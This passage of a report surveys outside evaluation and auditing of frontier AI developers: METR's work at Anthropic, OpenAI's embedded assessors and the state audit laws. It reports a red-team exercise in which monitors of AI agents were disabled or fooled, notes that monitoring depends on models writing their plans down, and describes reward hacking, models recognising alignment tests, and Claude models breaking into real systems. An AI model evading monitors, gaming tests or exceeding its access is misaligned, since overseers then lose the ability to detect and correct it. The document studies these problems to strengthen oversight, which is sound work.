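This separation is one of the most useful things an outside reviewer can provide. But evidence from months of public use exists only after a model is released. The August report covered an unreleased model that Anthropic called "Model 2", so there was no public use to draw on. Reviewers of unreleased models have to get their evidence from inside the company.

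Anthropic seems to have addressed some of the objections. METR wrote a second version of its review that dropped the point about the miscounted answer, because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. On its website, METR (2026) advised readers to use the first version, which covers the report as METR originally received it. In August, Anthropic also discussed how much AI was accelerating its research, rather than only denying full automation. METR then examined that acceleration using the company's own data, which is much better evidence than 16 survey answers.

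METR had also said it wanted to end Anthropic's right to veto its reviews. Anthropic gave up that right for the work that began in October, but it can still require redactions.

### The company as part of the risk

METR also produces its own assessments, in addition to reviewing developers' work. A reviewer who starts with the company's argument tends to adopt its list of threats, which was part of Leveson's criticism of safety cases.

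METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It assessed how the companies used AI internally, because METR considers risk to depend on a developer's procedures and norms as well as its models. METR said it had more direct access to private information and more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations. It wants such assessments to become regular across the industry.

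An experiment at Anthropic shows why procedures matter. A METR researcher spent weeks inside the company acting as a misbehaving model, to test the software that monitors AI agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, METR (2026) concluded that the models of the time would find this very hard, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

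The protection thus comes largely from being able to watch a model's planning. The monitors would be much weaker if Anthropic stopped watching it, or if a later model could plan without writing anything down. Testing the model alone would not reveal that Anthropic had stopped.

According to URIBurner's machine-generated summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR found no long-term power-seeking goals in production or training at any of the four companies. But METR acknowledged that monitoring had predictable gaps and that nobody had a standard way to interpret ambiguous behaviour, so this finding is only moderately reassuring.

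In *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR has since set out three questions it wants to answer about each developer. The first is what the company's internal incidents have shown, and whether its training might hide evidence of something worse. The second is whether its AI agents could get away with serious harm. The third is how much automation is speeding up the company's progress. Answering each one requires records that only the company has.

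### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord, under which AI companies promised to work with external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that METR staff had begun receiving "employee-like access". Six of them have Anthropic equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its results, and Anthropic cannot veto them (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

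SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture are also working as evaluators. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will try to provoke Claude models into harmful behaviour, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this type of work over five years (Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026)). Anthropic is in early talks with several more organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

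Embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow decisions about its release and talk to employees directly. This access could provide the evidence that was missing for the Carnegie Mellon reviewers, who had interviews but no data. But Anthropic admits that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

In July, after searching about 141,000 test transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

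Anthropic, not METR, found the fourth incident. It did so because someone outside the company was going to review the records, much as the prospect of an audit led AstraZeneca's managers to discuss their ethics principles. The break-in happened before Anthropic published its February risk report, but the company did not know about it at the time.

### Choosing one's own reviewers

Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence. They should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

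Accenture does not fit that description well. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture has many other clients, so the fees may matter little to it, but it has built so much of its work around Claude that it has reasons to want Claude to do well. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better but that neither exists yet. That is a fair reason to pay Accenture directly for now, but it does not make Accenture less dependent.

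METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to models and free usage. The main doubts about METR concern personal ties, size and power rather than money. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) says flatly that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

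METR's ties to Anthropic are a problem, but its published work suggests it doesn't simply approve what Anthropic writes. METR called the February evidence inadequate while Anthropic still had a veto, and in November it disagreed with the company about the early warning threshold. However, neither review challenged Anthropic's overall rating, so it is still unclear what happens when METR thinks a risk is unacceptable.

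Gyges's comments on size came a month before the six evaluators arrived. Six people working full time would match the 2,000 hours of the AstraZeneca audit in about eight weeks. That is a serious effort, but they have to keep up with a company whose models and safeguards change constantly. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access (EconoTimes). Repeatable tests would particularly help with redacted evidence, because a second evaluator could check the first one's results without publishing them.

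The objection about power is the hardest to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. A bank cannot choose or dismiss its supervisor, but Anthropic selected METR and, Gyges argues, can take back any authority it has given METR. If that happened, METR could tell the public but could not make Anthropic delay a model or fix a safeguard.

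## OpenAI's safety cases and embedded assessors

Anthropic's risk reports assess models that already exist, whereas OpenAI wants a safety argument while a model is still in training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, says companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that rewards a model for high scores.

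When the guidelines came out, OpenAI had stopped training its most capable models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, says the pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

### Documentation before training

The guidelines have three headings: technical safeguards, operational guidelines and investigations of misalignment incidents. It makes sense to include the third. If a company claims in its documentation that a model cannot leave its training environment, and the model then does so, the incident is a defeater for that claim. The ruptured duct on Nimrod XV227 should have had the same effect on the Nimrod safety case.

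OpenAI does not promise full safety cases, though. It calls them an "aspirational north star" and says it is still working on a framework to codify the practices. Training can therefore continue based on documents that fall short of a safety case, and it is not yet clear how far short they may fall.

The November account describes three stages in a model's life:

1. During research, the model stays in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Frontier training has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.
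2. When staff start to use the model, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors its behaviour closely.
3. After release, OpenAI adds protection against misuse and misalignment on a large scale.

A model needs a review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. The earlier review matters because a model can do damage inside a company long before customers have access to it. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases, which suggests the reviews constrain it to some extent. But OpenAI sets the requirements itself, so outsiders still need a way to check how it applies them.

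### Whether such a case can be rigorous

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Buhl and colleagues, proposed much of this two years earlier. It recommended that governments encourage companies to write and share safety cases, help develop third-party reviewers, and consider using the cases to judge compliance with future regulation.

Safety cases in established practice, such as those Feakins, Habli and Morgan discuss in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, support a decision to deploy a system. OpenAI's documentation has to support a decision to continue training, before the finished system exists.

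Long (2026), a doctoral student in York's safety assurance community, describes in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* how safety engineers normally begin. They first draw a boundary around the system. If it is too small, nobody deals with some of the risks, and if it is too large, the designer has to answer for things outside their control. The engineers then specify the operating conditions, and they usually consider harm from intended use, not from attacks.

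SMIRK's developers could do all of this because their system was fixed and drove on an empty simulated road. But a model's abilities change during training, so documentation written in week one may describe a much weaker model than the one in week ten. Setting attacks aside also makes little sense when the main worry is that the model itself might act as the attacker. Long concludes that it is unclear whether the usual methods work for advanced AI, because applying them raises unsolved scientific questions about how such systems behave.

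Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, goes further and opposes requiring a company to convince third-party auditors that a model is safe to deploy, and to halt development if it fails. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. The auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under heavy pressure to let progress continue. Companies would probably carry on as before, "but now with a stamp of approval".

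Westover also objects that blocking deployment comes too late, because someone could steal a dangerous model, or the recipe for it, before the company deploys it. OpenAI's guidelines partly answer this because they apply during training, but a thief could still take what the company has learned up to that point.

Westover would prefer simple restrictions for now, such as barring companies from using models less than six months old for AI research. An auditor can check a model's age much more easily than a safety argument. But the rule would treat harmless and dangerous models of the same age alike.

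OpenAI concedes that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because unexpected complexity emerges at each new level of capability. It argues that companies can start with guidelines and improve them as they learn. That is reasonable, but it does not explain what should happen in the meantime if a model is dangerous and the argument for its safety is weak.

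A stronger reply is that a claim can be useful even if nobody can prove it. An assessor can disprove a claim such as "the model has never tried to disable its monitors" by finding a single counterexample. This only helps if somebody looks hard for counterexamples and the company acts on any they find. Otherwise, people will treat the failure to find one as proof of safety, which is what Westover fears.

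### Why the assessors go inside

Until recently, outside evaluators often received a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend), argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. It notes that some of the worst risks may arise during a company's internal use of a model, and agrees with METR that a company's procedures matter as well as its models. It also says that tests of the finished model could not have caught that summer's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's systems, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

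*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the non-profit research organisation GovAI, makes a similar case and adds that a company can give assessors deeper access on its own premises, where its security controls are stronger.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes an evaluation, which is a particular test, from an assessment, which is a broader judgement about whether the evidence supports a claim. An assessment can also use documents, interviews and process reviews, which makes it close to integrated assurance.

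The playbook gives an example of why the broader judgement matters. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take humans about 13 hours. When people reviewed the records, they found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, where a model exploits a shortcut to get credit without doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

### The four agreements

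On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. They will examine different subjects:

| Assessor | Question | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would the safeguards detect it? | Selected models, training records, test results, monitoring systems and approved staff |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internal workings reveal about problems in a training run? | The internals of models, which it studies with its own software |
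| METR | What misbehaviour occurred in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that its tests and monitors missed? | Saved versions of the model, and records of its training, tests and monitoring |
| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | A handful of models, selected internal tests, many transcripts and safety case documentation |

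Apollo Research has the largest embedded team with published details. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work at OpenAI for four months. If they work full time, that is about 4,000 hours in total, twice as many as the AstraZeneca audit took.

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has a much shorter pilot, lasting six weeks from early December, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A fuller assessment is to follow in early 2027. Transluce's staff can read the raw reasoning of the models, at least one of which is for internal use only. The pilot examines OpenAI's tests more than its models. This is a useful check because every later claim about alignment depends on those tests.

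METR, which already has staff inside Anthropic, can set its own priorities within the training run it examines. It has also reached a preliminary agreement with OpenAI to reassess the monitors, which were stress-tested in an earlier exercise. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms.

Unlike the other assessors, Goodfire is working mainly for an audience of OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, although it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's independence, but helping a developer debug its training is closer to consultancy than to third-party assessment.

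OpenAI's protocols provide for conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is hard to avoid when people will handle secret models, but it gives OpenAI a say in who examines the company.

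### Checking Apollo's four claims

Apollo's assessment is the clearest example of outsiders testing a developer's argument. It concerns "subversion", where a model tries to undermine the alignment or control mechanisms that apply to it or its successors. In October, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) set out four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence to continue safely. The November agreement uses a version of these claims. The last column of the table below gives one way each claim could fail.

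| Claim in the agreement | What Apollo could examine | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not incentivise subversion. | Training data, saved versions of the model and records of changes to the training | A training task on which the model scored better by evading a check |
| Strong tests do not elicit subversion. | OpenAI's results and Apollo's own tests | The model behaved well because it recognised the tests. |
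| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use. | Monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged | An attempt that no monitor flagged |
| The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. | The reasoning that models write down | A model that can plan subversion without writing anything suspicious |

There is already reason to be careful about the first claim. Apollo Research says its earlier work with OpenAI found that models can increasingly favour the grader's preferences over the user's instructions as reinforcement learning progresses. This shows that training can reward something the developer did not want, though the behaviour is not subversion.

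The second claim is weaker if a model can recognise tests. OpenAI's playbook describes a test in which Apollo led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might cause OpenAI to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the versions without the threat.

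The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. Suppose that Apollo initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model attempted subversion during internal use, and then finds that the monitors flagged nothing. If the monitors would have caught an attempt 95% of the time, the chance of an attempt falls to about 0.6%. If they would have caught it only 30% of the time, the chance is still about 7%. (The percentages are invented, and the calculation ignores false alarms.) The strength of a clean record as evidence therefore depends on how good the monitors are. Apollo would also need to look at activity that the monitors did not flag, to find out what they missed.

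The wording of the claims changed slightly between October and November, and in two places the newer version is easier to satisfy. In October, tests had to suggest that the model has no propensity for subversion, whereas the November agreement says only that tests do not elicit it. A model that recognizes when it is being tested could satisfy the second wording but not the first. The October version also said that subversive reasoning "would be detected", while the agreement says it would be "detectable", which could be true even if nobody read the logs. The changes may just be loose drafting, but Apollo's reports should make clear which version they support.

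Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on the other three claims. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential material, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable.

A stricter rule covers what employees tell the assessors. Apollo can publish information from such a conversation only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, Apollo could look for a gap in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions, but not what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also makes an embarrassing fact harder to publish when the only evidence is somebody's word.

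By early December, it was doubtful whether Apollo could assess all four claims. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports a complaint from Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Within that scope, Apollo could still refute the first claim by finding a training task that rewarded subversion, but it could not confirm the claim for the rest of the training. It would also have very little basis for judging how models behaved when staff used them.

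### How the terms compare with outside proposals

Three sets of recommendations appeared in September, before OpenAI announced its agreements. GovAI's paper covers seven design questions: scope, information gathering, duration, timing, terms of engagement, disclosure and escalation. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter with over 100 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims, as Apollo's own pilot is meant to do.

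The table follows GovAI's questions. The middle column combines its recommendations with the Forum's conditions.

| Question | Recommended | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | At least the monitoring of internal AI agents, the agents' security controls and permissions, and model alignment | Mostly alignment and monitoring. None of the four has security controls as its main subject. |
| Information | The access of a senior employee doing similar work, and private conversations with staff | Selected models and records. Apollo may speak freely only with approved staff. |
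| Duration and timing | Continuous, starting now | Four months for Apollo and six weeks for Transluce, covering models in training and internal use |
| Terms | No other significant business with the company, and no payment that depends on the findings | Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI approves its staff and decides on requests for more access. |
| Disclosure | Detailed reports at least every quarter, with redactions only for critical interests and for a limited time | Public reports from Apollo and Transluce, with redactions |
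| Escalation | Clear procedures, and direct contact with the board | Transluce can go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. |

The agreements come closest to the recommendations on escalation. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee will also receive an unredacted copy of Transluce's findings, so OpenAI's managers could not hide a bad result from the people who oversee them. However, Transluce's published terms do not give it the power to stop a training run. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

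The disclosure terms follow the recommendations less closely. The AI Evaluator Forum would allow redactions only to protect critical interests in a few areas, such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property "and other non-public information". Almost everything an embedded assessor learns is non-public, so the category could cover most of a report. Transluce can at least tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

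Transluce also cannot publish results about internal-only models. This restriction matters because one of the main reasons to embed assessors is that the public knows so little about models before release. The board committee will see those results, but the public will have to wait until the models are released, which may never happen.

The Forum also wants protection against retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report. Transluce, for example, hopes to return in 2027 for a broader assessment but has not settled the details, so it will be negotiating further access with the company whose tests it is criticising. Nothing suggests that this will soften its report, but guaranteed access for a second assessment would remove any doubt.

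The people who wrote and signed these recommendations also have a stake in them. The Forum's signatories include Transluce's chief executive, a member of METR's policy staff and a co-founder of AIUC, and all three organisations work in evaluation or certification. More access would make their work easier and more valuable. They may well be right about what credible assessment needs, but a company could fairly ask for a standard written by somebody else.

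### What Altman pledged

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Mowshowitz welcomes the four agreements but says they do not meet that pledge. He calls the assessors good choices and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to accept them. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and does not mention Altman's promise. Mowshowitz reads this as a retreat but hopes the pilots will lead to something stronger.

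Transluce itself acknowledges the shortfall, saying that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. According to EconoTimes, Apollo had also said that its terms did not meet its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list contacts Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx thinks interviews are important because employees "tell you what you're missing".

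An assessor reading Cruise's internal messages the morning after its crash would probably have learned of the dragging before officials did. An employee with bad news is less likely to contact an assessor who has to tell the company first.

In reply, OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that it will share what it learns. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and that there is a process for getting statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on frontier assurance, said that the assessors have "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

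The lack of standards is a fair reason to begin with a pilot, and Anthropic has admitted the same problem. It is a weaker reason for keeping assessors out of Slack or requiring approval for conversations, because there were no standards when Altman made his pledge either. By November, OpenAI also had GovAI's paper and the Forum's letter to work from. OpenAI would be more convincing if it explained what harm each restriction prevents, such as the leak of a particular trade secret, so that assessors could propose a narrower one. Transluce plans to publish what access it requested and what OpenAI declined, so readers should be able to ask the company about specific refusals.

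## Audits under the White House Accord and state laws

OpenAI presents its agreements with outside assessors as part of what it promised under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the accord on 29 September 2026. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Its name comes from an executive order issued the same day, directing federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

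The accord is voluntary. Illinois passed a law in July that requires the largest developers to undergo annual audits from 2028. California and Virginia are instead starting by working out who should be allowed to conduct audits.

### Four layers of checking

The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers:

1. Internal controls. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. It should also make sure that its models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
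2. An internal team. These employees check that the controls and monitoring work as intended and that somebody fixes the problems they find.
3. An external auditor or evaluator. An independent outsider assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board. It receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

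The auditor reports directly to the committee, so a manager can't easily hide a bad result. But the layers can fail together. Three organisations signed the Nimrod safety case, one of them without reading the reports. If the auditor relies on the internal team's summary and the committee relies on the auditor's, four layers provide little more protection than one.

Mascellino's account of the accord also includes no level to which the controls must reduce risk. A monitor that catches half of a model's attempts to misbehave is "working" in some sense, so the auditor needs a more precise claim to check, and each company will have to supply its own.

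The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that, at the launch, the vice president also praised the administration's preference for working with the companies over regulating them. The accord allows that the government might eventually turn its measures into law. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

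### The dates agreed in December

The accord itself had no deadlines. On 3 December, the White House published some after its AI task force met the six companies (the announcement lists SpaceX where the September reports had xAI). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets them out:

| What each company will do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to keep watch on the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
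| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Present a dated roadmap for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring in minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent committee of the board meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The auditors will arrive up to a month before the minimum standards they could check the company against, which is a little odd. The board committees may also meet before any auditor has had time to report. Because the standards are internal, the six companies could have six different minimums.

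The published commitments set no deadline for the auditors to finish or for fixing what they find, and no penalty for a company that misses a date or abandons the commitments entirely. Such a company would mainly risk embarrassing itself, damaging its relationship with the White House, and perhaps strengthening the argument for binding rules.

Those are weak sanctions, but if the companies keep to the accord's dates, all six will have an outside auditor a year before the Illinois duty begins. Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside assessors at work.

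### What Illinois requires

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Illinois was the third state to impose safety duties on large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

The audit duty applies to a "large frontier developer", which is a company that meets two conditions. It must train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. That would take 10,000 chips about nine and a half months at 400 trillion operations a second each. The company and its affiliates must also have had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the accord's six signatories, but the Illinois duty would apply to either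 if it trained a model that large.

| | White House Accord | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to have an audit | The six companies that signed | Any developer above both thresholds |
| What the auditor examines | Whether the company's controls work | Whether the company complied with the Act's rules on frameworks and disclosure, and how good its internal controls are |
| Access | No terms announced | All materials the auditor reasonably needs, unredacted |
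| Who receives the findings | The board committee | The company, then the public and two state offices, with redactions |
| Start | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |

The Act requires each large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company decides whether a model could be dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use. The auditor reports whether the company substantially complied, describes any material deviations, and assesses internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible have enough authority to do the job.

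The audit is therefore largely a check against the company's own promises. A developer that sets very high danger thresholds could pass every year, while a more careful one could fail for breaking its own stricter rule. This gives companies a reason to promise less. The Act discourages that slightly by requiring a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

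The Act also covers only catastrophic risk. The threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A triage tool that wrongly sent patients to the waiting room one at a time would not meet this threshold, because the harm would be spread across separate incidents.

Unlike OpenAI's assessors, the Illinois auditor has a legal right to see the company's materials. However, the company can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions improve security, but an auditor without notes will find it hard to show a colleague the evidence for a finding.

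The right of access covers materials but does not mention conversations with staff, which Von Arx wanted OpenAI's assessors to have. The Act protects employees who work on serious safety incidents if they tell the state, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a danger. That list does not include the auditor, so an engineer who knows that somebody switched off a monitor would have clearer protection if they called the attorney general than if they told the auditor.

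The company has 30 days after receiving the audit report to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would harm its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and explain why. State officials have no explicit right to see the full version. Like the accord, the Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. It only requires the company to hire an auditor every year, so the first reports could appear as late as 2029.

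The accord is a voluntary pledge, so a company that signed it still has to meet these duties. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, but only one that requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's own.

### California and Virginia start with the auditors

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, resembles the Illinois law in most respects except the audit, according to DLA Piper (2026). Covered developers must publish a framework and comply with it, but no outside auditor has to check that they do. They must also publish transparency reports and send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk and reports of critical safety incidents. The attorney general can seek penalties, and WSGR Data Advisor notes that employees can sue over retaliation for whistleblowing.

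The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, calls this approach "trust but verify" in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from November. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies can check what the companies say. The report's 13 writers see the law partly as a way to collect evidence for better laws later, since nobody yet knows which rules will work. They also say that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", which suggests that the trust is further along than the verification. (The writers include staff of GovAI and Transluce, and one has since joined Anthropic.)

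In September 2026, California passed two laws about auditors. The bill tracker GovBuddy reproduces the first in *SB 813* (2026). The law gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organisations", auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. Applicants will have to describe their methods, and the agency will have to decide when to suspend or remove an organisation, for example over a conflict of interest.

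SB 813 does not require developers to hire one of these organisations, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the framework as voluntary. The bill does give companies a small incentive, because if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit to a recognised standard counts as relevant evidence, though it doesn't settle the case. Since an audit could help a company in court, there is reason to worry about how strict the standards will be.

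The second law, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered" audit without registering. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove offenders and refer them to the attorney general. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the rules because they already answer to their own state board. Industry associations opposed an earlier version of the bill in 2025, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

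SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. An evaluator who searches a training run for signs of scheming might not be doing that. If so, the new rules would not apply to much of the work now under way at Anthropic and OpenAI.

Illinois will require audits a year before California has to have its register of auditors in place. No developer will be obliged to use the register.

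Virginia has gone less far than Illinois or California. HB 797 requires a legislative commission to study how the state could license independent auditors and to recommend a bill, which lawmakers might consider in early 2027. This account comes from the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition campaigns for such laws, and its staff contributed to the Illinois bill and testified at hearings on the California bills.

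### One audit finding under each system

Suppose an auditor finds that a faulty update switched off a company's monitoring of its internal AI agents for three weeks. The company promises in its framework to monitor them continuously. Managers want to release the model behind those agents in ten days.

Under the accord, the finding goes to the board committee, which must make sure the company fixes the fault. The committee could also press managers to hold the release until staff have searched three weeks of unmonitored activity for signs of trouble. A board's power to stop a release is an advantage over the Illinois system, where state officials have no such power. But nothing in the reported terms requires the committee to seek a delay, and the public might never hear about the gap in monitoring. If the directors let the release go ahead, the auditor can do little except object or resign.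 A founder who controls the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, can also replace directors who cause trouble.

Under Illinois law, the auditor would record the gap as a deviation from the framework and recommend improvements. The company would then have 30 days to publish the report, so the model could be on sale for almost three weeks before the state or the public read about the problem. The company might redact the details of the failure on cybersecurity grounds.

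The attorney general could then sue the company for breaking its own framework. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, less than one day's revenue for even the smallest company that must be audited. Managers who expected a delay to cost more than the penalty might release the model and pay.

The Act has a faster procedure for emergencies, under which developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 72 hours. A faulty update that hurts nobody doesn't count as one. However, if a model deceives its developers to get around monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, the company must report it even if nobody has been hurt.

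Officials still could not use the Act to block the release over the audit finding. The closest thing it has to a licence is a disclosure statement, which a bad audit does not cancel. From January 2027, large developers must file this statement and pay a fee to develop or operate frontier models in Illinois. It lists addresses, owners and contact details.

The Act's ban on misleading statements might influence the managers more than the fine does. By the day of the release, the company must publish a transparency report summarising the steps it took to fulfil its framework, and it must not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance. Managers who know about the three-week gap therefore can't safely write that monitoring was continuous. They could disclose the gap, word the report carefully, or postpone the release until they have better compliance to report.

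### Who may audit

All of this depends on the auditor being competent and independent, and the accord does not define competence or independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, a commentary for Fortune, points out that two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai gives the example of an evaluator that helped design the controls, agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers might read as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and independent review of the assessors' work.

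Another auditor makes a similar complaint in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that a credible market protects the public and keeps bad auditors from undercutting good ones.

Both critics earn their living from audits, and Desai's article discloses that Schellman sells the kind of service it discusses. Rules that favoured accredited firms would bring them business and might shut out non-profit organisations like METR, whose staff know far more about how models misbehave than most auditors do. This conflict of interest doesn't make the criticism wrong, since a company could satisfy the accord's wording by hiring a friendly consultant. Desai also says that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

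To get both kinds of expertise, the Illinois Act requires the auditor to follow generally accepted auditing standards and to have experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accountancy firm could therefore bring in technical specialists, while an organisation like METR would need to show that it can work to auditing standards.

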